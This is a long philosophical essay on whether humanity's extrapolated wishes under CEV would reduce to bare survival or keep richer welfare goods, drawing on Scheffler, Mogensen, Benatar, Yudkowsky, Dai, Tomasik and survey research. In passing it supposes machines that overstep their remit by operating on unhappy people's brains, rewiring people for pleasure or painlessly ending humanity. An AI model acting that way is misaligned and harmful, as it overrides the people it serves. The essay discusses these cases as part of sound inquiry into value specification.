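In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns doubts that many people, when pressed, would stick to the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. On that definition, humanity ends when the last human dies, which would settle most of these cases. In her Last Man Standing case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus case, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched. The species survives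 in all three, yet she expects people who fear extinction to find these futures about as troubling as extinction. She also cites a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch and knows nothing of those before it. Frick thought that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

Three possible tests give different answers:

| Future | Living *Homo sapiens* | Active minds like ours | Lives that go well |
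|---|---|---|---|
| Stored genomes | No | No | No |
| Sleepers never woken | Yes | No | No |
| Minds running on computers | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Heavily altered descendants | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Stupid Virus | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | Yes | No |

Mogensen (2023) argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the choice between such tests depends on why you care about human survival. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will ask how closely future people resemble us, and may exclude very alien descendants. Someone who wants good values to govern the future will accept descendants with strange bodies and minds, provided they "become alien for the right reasons". That person might count descendants as human only if we could endorse each change in values along the way. The chain of selves in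 which Armstrong is "CEVed to death" would probably fail that test.

Mogensen adds that the choice of definition matters less over short periods. For the next few decades, almost any definition of human extinction refers to the same event. The difficulty is serious for a machine that plans for millions of years, or that could soon put everyone into cold storage.

Under CEV, the extrapolated people would have to define survival. They could arbitrarily choose the biological definition, which would make the instruction fairly definite. But to have a reason to prefer waking people to sleepers, or sleepers to genomes, they would have to care about something that the preferred option has and the other lacks.

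### Survival as a means and as an end

If people wanted humanity to survive only as a means to something else, survival could not be their only remaining wish. A survival-only result therefore requires people to want humanity to continue for its own sake, as many seem to.

The best-known case for thinking so comes from Scheffler's lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), in which "afterlife" means that other people go on living after you die. Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects most people to be deeply dismayed by this. He expects few to be indifferent because they would already be dead, or to decide whether the asteroid is good news by adding up the joy and suffering that would end. He also expects many to see less point in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for instance, would be working on a cure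 that almost nobody could ever use.

Much of that dismay might be about the early deaths of people we love. To set this aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end with the people already alive. In the novel, people lose interest even in immediate pleasures, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up their interest in sex. Scheffler finds widespread apathy and despair plausible in such a world. Yet in the real world, everyone now alive will also die, and we don't treat that as a crisis. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

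He also argues that we value humanity's continuation as more than a means to keeping faith in our projects. If a missing mineral in our diet made us lose that faith, we wouldn't value the mineral for itself. But we would see the end of humanity as a *reason* why our projects mattered less.

These are conjectures about how people would react, and Scheffler doesn't claim that everyone shares the attitude. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that the novel combines two losses, since the present generation dies and no other follows, so we can't infer from people's horror at both together which they think is worse. Hiller considers this an empirical question and recommends that philosophers turn to social science.

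Even if Scheffler is right, he describes a desire for much more than bare survival. On his account, to value something is partly to want it to last. People want successors who will continue their traditions, use their discoveries and remember their friends. If they stopped valuing all those things, they would lose many of their reasons for wanting successors. In the case of the sleepers, a cancer researcher whose future patients will never wake up has no more to hope for than one who expects the asteroid.

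In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) states that people have reasons to want the chain of generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". Meijers and Wolters, who reviewed the book, find the same concerns with humanity's continuation and its flourishing in his earlier work.

Another reviewer, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, thinks that parts of the 2018 book describe what we care about without justifying it. If we say we should worry about future generations because we love humanity, someone can still ask why we should love humanity. A machine carrying out CEV could reasonably start from a description, because it has to find out what people want. But even if people love humanity now, they might not after reflection. Greaves's own answer is broadly utilitarian. She thinks that future people matter, and that history will go enormously better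 if they exist and flourish. On that view too, survival is valuable because of the lives it makes possible.

Frick gives a more direct reason for valuing humanity as an end, which Mogensen discusses alongside the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Frick applies this to humanity, which he considers valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. This would explain why people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want the Earth to hold as many people as possible at once. But since the value comes from those capacities, a species of permanent sleepers would hardly have it. Frick also says that our reason is to keep humanity flourishing, not merely to see that it "grimly soldiers on".

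Mogensen doubts that humanity clearly qualifies for this kind of protection. Cohen meant it for things that are valuable on the whole, so he didn't extend it to unjust institutions. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Human activity is also destroying many of the existing species that people want to conserve.

Someone could still value the human species purely as a biological line, as a botanist might want a rare orchid to survive without thinking it enjoys anything. If everyone came to feel this way about humanity and cared about nothing else, the objection would be right. Environmental philosophers who value species for their own sake come closest to this attitude, but they also value many other species, some of which would do better without us.

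### Why some values outlast others

Someone might argue for a survival-only result without relying on reflection. Groups that neglect their own survival tend to disappear, along with their values. The Shakers, a celibate American religious sect, have almost died out. So over a long enough time, the values that remain should be those that help their holders survive.

A small advantage is enough. Suppose that 99 percent of people love music and their numbers grow by 1 percent in each generation. The other 1 percent care only about having descendants and grow by 3 percent. If children always keep their parents' values, the ratio of the second group to the first is multiplied by

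1.03/1.01 ≈ 1.02

in each generation. After about 470 generations the second group makes up 99 percent of the population.

Nobody in this example has changed their mind. The last music lovers could give the same reasons for loving music as the first, and nobody has refuted those reasons. We can use selection to predict whose values will be common in the distant future, but CEV concerns the wishes of people alive today, so a music lover's wishes count just as much if she will have fewer grandchildren.

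Selection could still affect the extrapolation if the machine simulated many generations, or a society in which ideas competed for attention. But Yudkowsky says that some ways ideas spread, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show, may not be worth extrapolating.

It's also doubtful that selection favours the wish for *humanity* to survive. It favours people who look after their own children, and perhaps their own group. If Ann spends her savings protecting the species from an asteroid, Ben benefits just as much and keeps his money. *Position* describes human values as products of pressures that favoured short-term survival and tribal cohesion, not the survival of large technological societies.

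None of this discredits the values that evolution did produce. Scheffler remarks that an evolutionary explanation of parental love wouldn't show that the love isn't real. Explaining how a value evolved doesn't settle whether people would keep it after reflection.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how a civilisation could survive while losing what we value. Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Play, humour, art and friendship may once have helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but in the new conditions minds that only work might copy themselves faster than minds that spend time on these things. In another scenario, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules, until perhaps no conscious being remains. The result could be a complex and highly productive civilisation that contains nobody whose welfare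 matters.

His remedy is worldwide coordination strong enough to control evolution, which he thinks would require a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level. A machine carrying out CEV might be able to do this. But if its only goal was survival and its definition of humanity included these successors, it would have no reason to interfere.

### Whether reflection would keep the wish to survive

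Some people who have thought hard about human existence have concluded that it should end. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a net harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who is never born therefore misses nothing and avoids the suffering, however slight, that comes with every life.

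A related and more widely held view, the procreation asymmetry, is that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to favour extinction, because if humanity continues, some future people will be miserable, and the happiness of the others won't count in favour of creating them.

Mogensen replies that this argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, and that believers in the asymmetry already have a reason to reject that assumption. His example, with the names changed, compares these outcomes:

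| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never born |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Ben's life in B is worth living, so by the asymmetry B is neither better nor worse than A. C is better than B because the same people exist in both, but in C their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. So C can't be worse than A, because then B would be worse than A too. Yet C differs from A only in that Ann is worse off, which is bad, and Ben exists, which is neutral. Adding worthwhile lives can therefore offset something bad, and a future with some miserable people needn't be worse than extinction. Mogensen finds a similar flaw in Benatar's argument.

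But such additions can also offset something good. Suppose Ann has 6 and Ben 1 in B, and each has 5 in C. The asymmetry implies that C is no better than A. Since C is better than B, B is also no better than A, even though Ann has gained. So someone who accepts the asymmetry may find it hard to say that humanity's survival would be better than its extinction, even if future life would be excellent. They might have no wish for humanity to survive, though they wouldn't have to want extinction.

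Negative utilitarians say the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they would have to approve of a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Mogensen points out that Smart overlooked other animals. An engineered pandemic, for example, would probably kill people without ending the suffering of most other species. Few philosophers now hold the full view, but many accept some form of the idea that suffering matters more than a lack of pleasure.

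It can also be hard to tell how much suffering the future would contain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, judge the future by the moral preferences people would have after reflection, which is close to the standard in CEV. They conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is probably good. But in one of their rough models, where people spread today's mixture of humans, farmed animals and wild animals through space, the future was good on balance if each creature's welfare counted in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counted in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives small animals much more weight, since a creature with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons then counts for a hundredth as much as a person instead of a ten-thousandth.

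The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably favour ending it eventually. CEV takes account of people's attachments, so the wish for survival might remain. But it also takes account of some people's wish to be more impartial.

Even very few such people would be enough to prevent unanimity. Suppose each of 8 billion people independently has a chance q of opposing survival after reflection. The chance that nobody does is

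(1 − q)^8,000,000,000.

If q is one in a billion, the probability of unanimity is about 0.03 percent. This calculation unrealistically assumes independence, since people change one another's minds, but it shows how fragile unanimous support would be. Under a rule of unanimity, the dissenters would remove the instruction to prevent extinction, though their wish for extinction wouldn't be granted either. A rule that weighed wishes against each other would probably keep the instruction.

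Many of the dissenters would object to suffering, not to human beings as such. Someone who prefers extinction to a future full of misery may be glad for humanity to survive in a future with very little of it. A strict follower of Benatar wouldn't accept even that future, since a good life still contains some pain. But other dissenters could more easily support "humanity survives and nobody lives in agony" than "humanity survives", because the shorter instruction allows Hell on Earth. Most people who aren't dissenters would presumably prefer the longer instruction too.

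### How long futures multiply what they contain

A machine with many values might still put survival first in most of its decisions. If the risk of extinction is a constant r per century, the expected length of the future is about 1/r centuries. A risk of 0.1 percent per century gives an average of 1,000 centuries, or 100,000 years. Reducing the risk to 0.01 percent raises the average to a million years.

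If each century is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction, the expected value of the whole future is roughly v/r. Reducing the risk to a tenth of its current level therefore does as much good as making every century ten times better. Once people live well, it may be impossible to make their lives ten times better but still possible to keep reducing the risk.

This also explains why long delays can be worthwhile. Suppose people can build a powerful machine in 10 years with a 10 percent risk of extinction, or in 110 years with a 5 percent risk, and that afterwards a good future would last a million years. Waiting costs a century of that future, so the expected lengths are

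0.90 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 years and 0.95 × 999,900 = 949,905 years.

Waiting is better by this measure, but nearly everyone alive at the start would die before the machine was ready, including those who had hoped it would cure ageing. The goal of humanity's survival can therefore conflict with individuals' wish to go on living.

The same formula shows why the content of the years still matters:

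| World | Value of each century | Risk per century | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 8 | 0.1% | 8,000 |
| Guarded and dull | 2 | 0.01% | 20,000 |
| Guarded and worthless | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Guarded and miserable | −1 | 0.01% | −10,000 |

A machine that adds up value over time and a machine that cares only about survival would both choose the guarded, dull world over the free one, so we couldn't tell them apart by that choice alone. But the survival-only machine would be equally satisfied with any guarded world. The value-adding machine would prefer the free world to a guarded one where life was worthless or miserable, because each additional century of misery would lower the total.

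The preference for the dull world depends on adding up value across the centuries, which people may not want to do for everything they value. Mogensen suggests that the film director Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*, even though his later films have some merit. Someone who judges human history the same way might prefer a shorter and freer future.

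In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots arrive with orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over cooking and driving, keep people away from dangerous tools and sports, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Such robots might reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, so this way of life could last for millions of years.

Yudkowsky gives a rough formula for what goes wrong when a machine has too short a list of goals. He writes human motivation as a sum

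U = U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + …

with hundreds of terms, though he says that people don't really work this way. Williamson's robots act on perhaps two of the terms, staying alive and avoiding distress, and ignore liberty and the rest. A machine that cared only about survival would act on just one.

### Other minimal conditions

Other proposals also start from a short list of conditions, but they don't treat those conditions as everything worth wanting. *Position* sets a minimum standard for AI systems in which competence is the objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how a system may pursue it. For example, an assistant may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Refusing a request always satisfies the constraints, so a system with only constraints could refuse everything. To avoid this, *Position* judges competence by how well the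 system helps with a goal that the user supplies.

Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which Mogensen quotes, also goes beyond extinction to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". Avoiding existential risk in this sense would rule out the vault of sleepers, but applying the definition requires knowing which developments are desirable.

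Survival can work as a constraint in the same way. Write s(p) for the chance that humanity survives under plan p, and W(p) for how good the resulting world would be according to people's other wishes. The machine could then

maximise W(p), subject to 1 − s(p) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest risk of extinction it may accept. The earlier example compared plan A, a free world with a 90 percent chance of survival and a worth of 8, with plan B, a world of bunkers with a 95 percent chance and a worth of 2. If ε is 10 percent, both plans are allowed and the machine chooses the free world. If ε is 5 percent, only the bunkers are allowed. To choose between these limits, people have to decide how much risk a free life is worth, and someone who wanted nothing but survival would always choose the lower one.

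## What welfare content would remain, and why

People would accept some risk of extinction for a free life only if they still wanted the things a free life contains. The case that CEV would keep rich welfare content starts from the fact that people now want many things.

### Two hundred and forty-five drives

Yudkowsky represents human drives as a sum, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on. Ten commandments would at best give a machine rough copies of the first ten terms, so its judgments would sometimes differ from people's even on those ten, and it would leave out U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ entirely.

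The number 245 is only an illustration, but if the drives mattered equally and simply added up, a machine that served ten of them perfectly would give people roughly 4 percent of what they want. A machine that served all but one would fall only about 0.4 percent short.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Value is Fragile* argues that losing one piece can be far worse than that. It describes three minds, each with almost the whole of human value:

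- The first lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time.
- The second doesn't care whether its feelings correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but has done neither.
- The third doesn't value subjective experience. It makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

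Yudkowsky thinks each of these futures would be worth almost nothing. That makes sense if some components of value multiply instead of adding, since a product is zero whenever one factor is zero. LessWrong's overview page *Complexity of Value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value, though he also calls making such a short list a fool's errand.

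Boredom may be less peculiar to humans than Yudkowsky suggests. Any intelligent agent benefits from accurate beliefs, and from exploring, because it may learn something useful. *Value is Fragile* replies that most such agents would explore only as long as it was useful and then repeat the best option they had found, whereas humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's posts on "Fun Theory" describe in more detail what a good future would contain, including how much challenge and novelty people would want if a machine could do everything for them. In *Value is Fragile* he summarises his preferred future as one where conscious beings have enjoyable and varied experiences, stay in touch with reality, and learn, discover and choose freely.

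Arbital's *Complexity of value* tests whether all these goods are merely means to happiness, using a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. Freedom often makes people happy, but a powerful machine designed only to maximize happiness would look for the best means available. It would probably make a vast number of brains and set them to maximum happiness, without giving them any freedom. Anyone who thinks this outcome leaves out something important must value other things besides happiness.

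### What psychology shows about present values

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, survey evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women, asked which face they found more attractive, and handed them the photograph they had chosen. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, giving reasons such as her smile even when they had picked a solemn face.

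Other studies in the survey found that the smell of fresh bread, or a foul smell too faint to notice, affected people's moral judgments. Brain research suggests that at least two processes interact when people judge something's value. One repeats whatever brought rewards before, and the other predicts what an action will lead to.

The survey gives good reasons to think nobody could write down their own values by introspection, but it also suggests that people would disown some of the complexity in those values. Hardly anyone believes a nearby bakery should affect what is right, so extrapolation would presumably remove its influence. Muehlhauser and Helm say that extrapolation may simplify a person's values, and ask whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. They also speculate that habits may hide a more consistent set of values in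 the system that predicts consequences.

Wei Dai turned the same point into an objection in *What's Wrong with Simplicity of Value*. Evolution explains why people have so many motives, but if their real values are those they would endorse after reflection, they might discard most of these motives as mere behaviour. Dai thought he might well drop boredom, since he sometimes wished he were harder to bore. The only reason he could find for disliking an easy, repetitive future was that he wanted to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. He also found it unclear why he would keep his sympathy for others after enough thought. He argued that people need reasons to turn a feeling into a value, not just reasons to discard it, a standard that also applies to the wish for humanity to survive.

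One commenter replied that simple goals are very rare among all possible goals. A brain holds an enormous amount of information, and expecting it all to reduce to one simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that much of this information is irrelevant to what a person values. For example, some people with Tourette's syndrome swear involuntarily, but this doesn't mean they value swearing.

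Even if most of a person's wishes are irrelevant in this way, losing every one of them is a strong requirement. Suppose survival is one of 245 wishes and is certain to last, while each of the other 244 has an independent 5 percent chance of surviving reflection. On average about 12 of them would remain, and the chance of losing them all would be

0.95²⁴⁴ ≈ 0.000004.

If each wish had only a 1 percent chance of remaining, the probability of losing them all would still be about 9 percent. The calculation fails if a single argument can remove many wishes at once, as "only happiness matters" might. A survival-only result is therefore plausible only if some general argument removes every wish except survival. Free editing of desires would have this effect under the future-value rule, but not under the present-value rule.

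### Goods that suit almost any life

Nobody knows what extrapolated people would pursue, so a sensible guess is that they'd agree on goods that help with almost any pursuit. After reflection, a person might become a nun, a physicist or a racing driver, but constant severe toothache, illness or imprisonment would interfere with all of these lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. His examples include liberties, opportunities and income.

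But this argument has the same weakness as the objection's argument for survival. It shows that people want these goods as means, so they might stop wanting them if they lost their other aims or found better means. A person who can replace a damaged body part overnight has less need to stay healthy, and a person who gets everything from a superintelligence hardly needs an income. The wish for a good is more likely to last if people also want it for its own sake. The table gives rough guesses for five goods.

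| Good | Does it help with most aims? | Do people want it for itself? | What might weaken the wish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from agony | Yes | Almost everyone does | A belief that suffering purifies |
| Health | Yes | Some do | Bodies that are easy to repair |
| Company | Often | Most do | A settled love of solitude |
| Freedom | Yes | Many do | Trust in a wiser guardian |
| Discovery | Sometimes | Many do | Already knowing the answers |

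The wish to be free from agony looks the most likely to remain. People's dislike of agony doesn't depend on a theory that new facts could refute, and they want relief even when it serves no further goal. Some believe that suffering serves a higher purpose, but many of those beliefs depend on disputed claims about gods or souls. Even if this were the only wish to remain besides survival, it would rule out a secure world full of miserable people.

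Freedom is less certain to remain, because someone who wants it mainly as protection against bad rulers might give it up to a reliably good guardian. But people who mind having their lives run for them would still have some reason to want freedom, even under a good guardian.

### What people wish they were

CEV also takes account of the changes people would like to make in themselves, and many of these changes would add desires or strengthen them. Muehlhauser and Helm give three invented examples, and in two of them the person wants to gain or regain a desire. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Ryan lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still desired her. In the third example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't.

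Kindness matters most to whether welfare content would remain. If Ann becomes kinder, she minds more when Ben is in pain and is more pleased when he's happy, so she can't be indifferent between a future of happy people and one of wretched people. If most people want to be kinder, extrapolation should give welfare more weight than it has now. Wisdom doesn't guarantee this, since a wise person may care about fewer things, but people who hope to become wiser usually hope to pursue better things rather than nothing.

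This argument depends on what people aspire to. Some want to be tougher, purer or more feared, and a person who hopes to become a stricter servant of a harsh god may not become kinder. Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolation seeks out "the light in human nature", by which he meant things like love, laughter, fairness and juvenile mischief, but he immediately added that he wasn't sure about this part.

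### Nothing else to draw on

When people asked why anyone should care about extrapolated wishes, Yudkowsky answered that CEV works through the same human minds that make people care about love, laughter and fairness. If a moral argument is so clear that every open-minded person must accept it, the extrapolated people will accept it too. He allowed that such an argument might exist but thought a single unifying theory of what matters was unlikely.

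The standard for improving people also has to come from people as they are. *Rationality Reading Group*, a set of summaries of Yudkowsky's essays, makes a similar point about reasoning in general. People can examine their minds only by using those same minds, so they can't discard every assumption before they begin to judge.

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to keep her love of music. She'll consult her other values, such as her dislike of boredom and her affection for the friends she sings with, and these will probably favour keeping it. To end up wanting only survival, she would have to give up her other values one by one, and approve each loss by the values she still had.

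That could happen, since rich starting material doesn't guarantee a rich result. But some values tend to last because the people who hold them resist losing them. A commenter in the discussion of Dai's post cited the desire for varied experiences and the desire to protect loved ones. A father who loves his daughter has a strong reason to refuse an edit that would make him stop. Another commenter objected that people also resist losing many false beliefs, and that this is no reason to keep them. The objection has force if the father could be mistaken in loving his daughter, as he could be about her age. But if there's no fact he could be wrong about in loving her, it's hard to see what would count against his love.

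Protecting one's values from change can also preserve a preference for simplicity. One commenter said he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his own. Both might then reason carefully and still end up with very different values. So humanity as a whole might not agree on either a simple or a complex set of values, but people with different ideals can still prefer an equal split of the world to bare survival.

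Reflection may also rank values without discarding any. Another participant enjoyed funny websites but approved more of writing a novel. He disapproved of the websites only when they kept him from writing. He argued that it would be a mistake to delete a desire merely because another outranks it, since people might later find a way to satisfy both desires. A superintelligence could make such conflicts rarer by giving people more time and resources.

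### Happiness or the absence of suffering

Reflection might still lead everyone to a single value other than survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes the usual utilitarian view that only welfare, pleasure or something similar is valuable for its own sake. On this view, friendship and knowledge matter only to the extent that they contribute to that value.

Such a result would keep one part of welfare and might lose everything else, including humanity. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a machine told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasurable experience. If the programmers specified human pleasure, the machine could rewire people to feel it while lying motionless on the ground, since neuroscience suggests that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation.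 A machine told only to minimise human suffering might use Smart's painless weapon.

These results are nearly the opposite of the survival-only result, because a pleasure-maximising machine would preserve people only if that increased pleasure. If reflection did simplify human values, it might well remove the wish for humanity to survive and keep the concern for how experience feels.

The horror most people feel at these futures is evidence that they now value things other than pleasure. It is weaker evidence about what they'd think after reflection, since a convinced utilitarian might learn to overcome it. But utilitarianism is less simple than it looks. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that utilitarians have to decide what counts as a pleasure, whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximise the total or the average, and how to compare infinitely large worlds. Changing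 any one of these choices can lead to very different preferences. The commenter said that in 60 years utilitarians had not produced a version precise enough to program. Dai replied that until recently they'd had little reason to try.

In *CEV: A Utilitarian Critique*, Brian Tomasik gives preventing suffering much more weight than happiness, and he doesn't expect humanity's extrapolated wishes to match his priorities. Some people want to spread life through the universe however much it suffers, to protect wild nature from interference, or to see sinners burn forever. Learning more would change some of their minds, but Tomasik notes that people who have thought hard about abortion still disagree, and he concludes that some human intuitions can't be reconciled. He would accept a reasonable extrapolation of his own values but doesn't want these other values included. He thought a universe of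 paperclips might contain far less suffering than one that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes.

One reader thought Tomasik underestimated people's concern for animals. The public buys meat from cruel farms but also supports laws against animal cruelty, so its concern might grow if it thought about the connection. The reader thought Tomasik's low weight on happiness was much less likely to win general support. Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems, but remained apprehensive about CEV's conclusions. He worries that CEV would preserve too many human values, which doesn't support the survival objection.

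The mathematician Olle Häggström raised a different problem for happiness as a goal. Nearly everyone rejects a future in which people lie in bed with electrodes stimulating their pleasure centres, and he thinks this is because they would have nothing left to strive for. A good future must therefore be missing something that people can strive for. But supplying the missing thing would seem to make that future better, and repeating this step would eventually put people back in bed with the electrodes. If so, no future would be good enough.

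The argument that only bare survival would remain skips over intermediate futures. If striving is valuable, supplying what people strive for also takes something away. A helicopter ride to the summit saves a climber effort but spoils the climb. At some point, supplying more will take away more than it adds, and the best future is the one just before that point. People's wishes for success and for effort conflict, but people can still rank the possible balances between them.

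### Complex values with a simple outcome

Dai also argued that complex values needn't lead to a complex outcome. Suppose people value ten goods, such as friendship and art, with diminishing returns, and also value pleasure without any diminishing returns. Let xᵢ be the resources that go to the i-th good and y the resources that go to pleasure. The value of a world is

W = 100 × (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln x₁₀) + y.

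An extra unit spent on a good adds about 100/xᵢ, and an extra unit spent on pleasure always adds 1. It is therefore best to spend 100 units on each good, or 1,000 in all, and everything else on pleasure. Pleasure then gets half of the resources if there are 2,000 units and 99.9 percent if there are a million.

The richer world still has the ten goods other than pleasure, in the same amounts as before, though someone looking at it might conclude that its people valued only pleasure. Those ten goods still matter because W falls without limit as any xᵢ approaches zero, so the welfare of a nearly uniform universe can depend on a small part of it that is full of friendship and art.

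The reverse mistake is to infer from a complex outcome that someone valued more than one thing. A machine whose only goal was to fill the universe with pleasure would have to build starships and master nuclear fusion, and an agent that wanted only as many offspring as possible might create an immensely varied civilisation. A machine whose only goal was human survival might also develop elaborate technology to protect people. To find out which values a result contains, people have to ask which changes would make the world better or worse.

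### Evolved human nature as an anchor

If reflection can lead to such different conclusions, a designer could limit it by defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans, as social animals, have evolved to share. The machine would use evolutionary psychology to identify these preferences, and would reflect on them only where they clearly fail to fit the modern world.

This approach keeps much of everyday welfare. People like flowers, parks, seashores and mild temperatures, as well as honesty, fairness and some freedom. They also strongly want humanity to survive. A machine would treat extinction as almost the worst possible outcome and avoid other irreversible choices that people might regret. But its constraints would also include a less strict requirement that people flourish.

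The shared preferences clearly rank some pairs of possible worlds, such as a world with people and one where a machine has killed them all, but leave other pairs unranked. Many utility functions fit this partial ranking, so societies could still choose their own balance between, say, individual liberty and group loyalty. Some shared values may also be conditional. If people who grow up in danger tend to care more about loyalty, that response to danger might itself be part of human nature.

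Reflection is needed when evolved desires harm the people who have them. Humans evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and now these desires contribute to diabetes and heart disease. A machine could let people eat what they like, change their desires, or invent better drugs to control appetite. Where no easy remedy exists, it would extrapolate people's wishes, though perhaps only a limited distance. So this approach needs a version of CEV after all. Limiting the extrapolation would prevent some of the drift that turned Armstrong 1 into Armstrong 7, but people would have to decide where to set the limit.

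The most serious objection is that evolution also gave people ambition, tribal loyalty and a taste for dominance. Concern for all of humanity seems to be a late development, and people with modern weapons still kill each other over group loyalties. A defender can answer that intelligent people adapt, and in a connected world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe. This may be right, but then concern for everyone comes largely from reflection.

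The approach could also discard moral concerns that reflection would keep. Under one version, people should give moral weight only to beings that evolved, so a conscious machine's suffering wouldn't count for its own sake. Critics reply that suffering matters whatever causes it. If kindness is one of the values people most want to strengthen, it seems arbitrary to let its evolutionary origin set its limits.

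Stories about why a trait evolved are much easier to invent than to test, and a complete account of human values would require enormous progress in psychology. If a few percent of people turned out to have different inherited preferences, someone would still have to decide whether those preferences counted.

### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures*, a series of essays that William MacAskill and co-authors published in 2025 at the research organisation Forethought, separates two ways of improving the future. People can make it more likely that humanity survives, or they can make the future better if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a surviving future would on average be 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then

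0.80 × 0.10 = 8 percent of the best.

Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and its future if it survives would be 10 percent as good as the best possible one. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value of the future is 8 percent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent. Making the future as good as possible, with no change in the chance of survival, would raise it to 80 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a survival-only result could leave out even if nobody in the future was miserable.

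Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future could seem wonderful and still fall far short of the best one. People might be rich, healthy and free, yet treat animals or digital minds terribly, or waste most of the resources in space. If the value of a future is a product of several factors, modest flaws add up quickly. Five factors at 80 percent each give

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent.

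*Convergence and Compromise* argues that people are unlikely to agree on the best future. People with different moral views often agree today because they need the same things, such as health, wealth and peace. With far greater power, they could pursue their ultimate aims directly, and those aims might have little in common. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement can both support a hospital, but they would want to use a galaxy very differently.

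Moorhouse and MacAskill also question whether people would reflect seriously and then act on their conclusions. CEV partly avoids this problem because the machine does the extrapolating and acts on the result, but their concern about moral truth still applies. If what is good depends on people's own attitudes, people who start with different attitudes may have no reason to reach the same conclusion, however well they reason.

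People who disagree about the best future can still agree on a very good one. Someone who wants pleasure and someone who wants achievement can both reject slavery and agony, and each may gain a great deal by sharing the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some hope in such trades, though they warn that threats could destroy much of the value.

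## What studies show about reflection, agreement and the wish to survive

Researchers can question people as they are now, sometimes after a few minutes or days of extra thought, but not as they would be after extrapolation. The answers bear on the survival-only argument because it starts from present wishes and holds only if nearly all of them disappear.

### Whether survival is enough

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between the first two. He thought it lay between the last two, because only extinction takes away the whole future.

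Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 British participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, and those who did then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. Someone who thinks losing the last 20 percent is worse than losing the first 80 presumably cares about something besides the number of deaths. Schubert and colleagues describe such a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

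Separate groups read different versions, and 855 Americans later took the same test. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
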